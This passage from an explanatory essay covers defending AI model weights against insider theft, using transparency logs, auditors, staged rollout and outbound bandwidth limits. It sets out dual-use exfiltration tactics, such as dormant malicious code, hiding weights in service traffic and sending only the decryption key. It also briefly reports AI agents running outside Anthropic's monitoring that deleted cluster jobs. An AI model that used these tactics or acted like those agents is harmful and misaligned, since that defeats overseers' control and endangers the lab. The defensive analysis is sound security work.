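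PCC is still vulnerable to flaws that both Apple's reviewers and outside researchers miss. Apple also gave itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image. A harmful image could therefore do damage before any outsider could inspect it, although the evidence would remain.

### When the images are secret

PCC works partly because the people it protects control the devices that do the checking. In an AI lab, the owner of the weights also runs the servers, and a key-release service administered by insiders does the checking that the user's phone does in PCC. The log therefore adds little unless the rule requiring a log entry is as hard to change as the release policy itself.

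A lab also has reasons to keep its images secret. Its serving software may reveal how its models work and contain methods that competitors want to copy. Publishing the software would also help attackers look for flaws, and a single flaw could expose the weights. Therefore, only employees or contracted auditors can read the images.

The witnesses can still be outsiders, because they see only hashes. A lab could ask a university, a competitor and an auditing company to witness its log without showing them any code. They would learn how often the lab releases software, but little else. (If someone could guess the contents of an entry, they could confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.)

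The small number of auditors is a bigger weakness. Anyone can inspect PCC, but a lab might have only five auditors, few enough for someone recruiting insiders to approach them all. The auditors should not write or approve code for the host image, and should report to someone outside the engineering teams. The lab can test how well they find flaws by occasionally giving them an image with a planted one, on servers without real weights.

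Besides the image hash, auditors need each entry to include the commit, the names of the people who approved it, the three builders' reports and any exceptions. The lab should also log every key release and every change to the key release policy. Auditors can then look for an image that received a key without a matching software release, which would suggest that somebody had bypassed the pipeline. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues similarly requires continuous checks of what accelerators are running, with a tamper-evident log.

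If Ana and Ben release a harmful image, its log entry will look like an ordinary release with two approvals. An auditor has to find the harm by reviewing the code, which takes time.

### Waiting before an image reaches the weights

A lab can create that time by making each image wait between entering the log and receiving the key. Unlike AWS, whose first deployment wave already reaches production servers, a lab that worries about theft should begin with servers that hold nothing valuable. The invented lab might use this schedule:

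| Time since the log entry | Where the image may run | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Test servers with random numbers in place of weights | Read every change since the last release and run AI reviewers on it |
| Day 3 | Servers with a small model that the lab could afford to lose | Look for unexpected outbound traffic |
| Day 7 | A few servers with the best model | Compare their traffic with that of servers on the old version |
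| Day 9 | All servers | Continue monitoring |

The key-release service should enforce the schedule using the times when the witnesses signed the log, so that an administrator can't backdate an entry.

If the auditors had a 10% chance each day of finding a harmful change, they would have a 27% chance of finding it within three days, 52% within seven and 77% within 14. The 10% is invented, and the results for the longer periods are probably too high, because auditors can share blind spots just as reviewers do.

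Watching the early servers is less reliable than reading the code, because harmful code can stay inactive at first, as Makwana's script at Fannie Mae was designed to. Ana's code could behave normally until a set date, or until it detects weights that look real. The auditors should therefore be suspicious of any code that behaves differently on test servers.

A waiting period does the most harm when the lab has to fix a flaw that attackers already know about. If the lab needs five urgent patches a year and waits a week for each, it will spend 35 days a year running software with known flaws. It therefore needs a faster route for urgent patches, and an insider will try to exploit that route. Ana could find a real flaw, keep it secret until a Friday evening, then report it and offer a fix that also contains her malicious code.

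Several rules make this harder:

- Someone other than the person who reported the flaw writes the fix.
- The urgent release contains only that fix, so reviewers have little to read.
- An auditor has to approve it as well as the usual two people.
- The lab tightens its limits on outbound data until the auditors have finished a full review.

The urgent route also requires the auditor's approval, so a knowing conspiracy would need three people. If nobody can review the patch in time, the lab can take the affected servers offline, which interrupts service but doesn't expose the weights.

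AI can shorten the review. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company uses Claude to help re-review minor updates to already approved changes and to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. A lab should be careful about relying on this for the host image, because an insider might try to hide a malicious change in a minor update after approval.

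### How long it takes to copy 2 terabytes

If reviewers and auditors all miss the harmful code, the thief still has to get the weights out. The time this takes is

*t* = 8*S* ÷ *r*,

where *S* is the size of the file in bytes and *r* is the outbound limit in bits per second. (A byte has eight bits.) For the invented lab's 2-terabyte file and a limit of 1 gigabit per second, this gives 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

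| Outbound limit | Whole file (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) | A tenth of the file (0.2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 18.5 days |

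The figures in the third column are for a thief who rounds each 16-bit weight to 4 bits. The rounded copy would be somewhat less accurate, but often good enough to use. If the lab already stores its weights in 4 bits, the thief has much less to gain from rounding.

A thief who copies a tenth of the weights usually doesn't get a working model. That tenth can still be valuable if the lab built its model from a public one, because the thief may need only the differences between the two. A thief can also take one part now and another after the next release. The lab should therefore limit the total data that leaves each month as well as how fast it leaves.

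These times matter only relative to how long the lab takes to notice the theft. The US State Department noticed the theft of its email about a month after it began. A thief limited to 10 megabits per second could copy the whole file in less than a month. At 1 megabit per second, the thief would have 16% of the full file or 65% of the compressed copy after a month. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about ten months after they began inserting their backdoor, which is long enough to copy the full file even at 1 megabit per second.

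A lab can choose its limit by rearranging the formula. If it expects to notice a theft within 30 days and wants the thief to have at most a tenth of the compressed copy by then, the limit has to be about 0.15 megabits per second.

A lab should be cautious about how quickly it expects to notice copying. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which AI agents running outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. An agent that had only copied data would not have left such an obvious sign.

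### Small secrets and large services

A limit on outbound data protects the weights because they are large, but it does not protect the key that decrypts them. A typical key is 256 bits and would take about a quarter of a millisecond to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. Ana could download the encrypted weight file in advance and have her image send out only the key.

The lab therefore has to put the encrypted file behind the same limit as the decrypted weights and find any existing copies elsewhere. If it can't find them all, it should encrypt the weights again with a new key and delete the old key. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a related control, technical restrictions that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

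Popular services are also a problem, because their normal output can be larger than the model. A server that produces 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, about four bytes each) per second sends 0.16 megabits per second, well under a 1-megabit limit. But a thousand such servers together send 160 megabits per second, or 2 terabytes in about 28 hours. A harmful software image that hid weights in a tenth of that traffic could send the whole 2-terabyte file in about 12 days. The lab should therefore limit the total that leaves the protected area and watch for individual accounts that receive unusually large amounts.

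### The limits in the SL5 draft and at Anthropic

Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that caps the data leaving each Weight Enclave, the isolated area around a protected model. The cap must hold even if nobody detects the theft. They don't set a figure, because the right one depends on the model's size and the attackers the lab expects, and they list the thresholds as an open question.

The draft assumes that a protected model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. This condition is easier to meet in the draft's main scenario, a lab that uses its best models internally to automate research, than in a public service with a thousand servers.

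The draft suggests ways to reduce outbound data. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave. The lab can also remove the model's written reasoning before sending out the answer. If the model writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, this cuts outbound traffic by 95%. For research, the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave would carry it out.

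Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, since the draft also prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. This prohibition could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. One speculative option in the draft is for sites to exchange training updates once a day on such media. The lab would also need two people to handle every drive, because one employee could carry 2 terabytes in a pocket.

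Anthropic has described outbound limits since May 2025. It called its first version preliminary and, unlike many of its other controls, experimental. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying weights. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

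In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that limits on outbound data make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". Its August report still listed them among ten notable controls, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. None of these documents gives a transfer speed, so outsiders can't tell whether copying the weights would take hours or months.

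Anthropic's 2025 report also described the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which Anthropic thought might eventually be necessary. By October 2026, Anthropic had run workloads in prototype isolated environments to find out how much the isolation would slow its staff. It had not focused on giving these environments matching physical security.

### Equipment that the image can't reconfigure

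Ana's image could ignore a limit that the server enforces on itself. If the limit is a firewall rule in the kernel, a harmful kernel can delete it. If it is a setting on the network card, the card's firmware may come through the same pipeline. The lab should therefore enforce the limit on a separate device that sits between the servers and the outside network and does not accept commands from the servers.

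The most reliable limit on outbound data is physical. Someone who controls a fast switch can raise a limit set in software, but a network port built for 10 megabits per second can't send data any faster. To raise that limit, an insider would have to replace the port by hand. The lab would have to do the same when its needs changed, which is inconvenient.

The limit on outbound data has to cover every way data can leave a server. A server's management controller often has its own network port, and servers also send data to backup systems and monitoring tools. Even error reports can contain pieces of memory. Apple faced the same problem in PCC and requires that collecting error logs and performance figures not undermine users' privacy.

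The device that enforces the limit also needs software updates. If these go through the lab's normal pipeline, Ana and Ben can release an update that raises the limit before they release the image that copies the weights. The device's updates should have a separate signing key and different approvers, and its administrators should have no role in releasing the host image. The lab can test the whole arrangement by trying to send out a 2-terabyte file of random numbers and recording how much gets through before somebody stops it.
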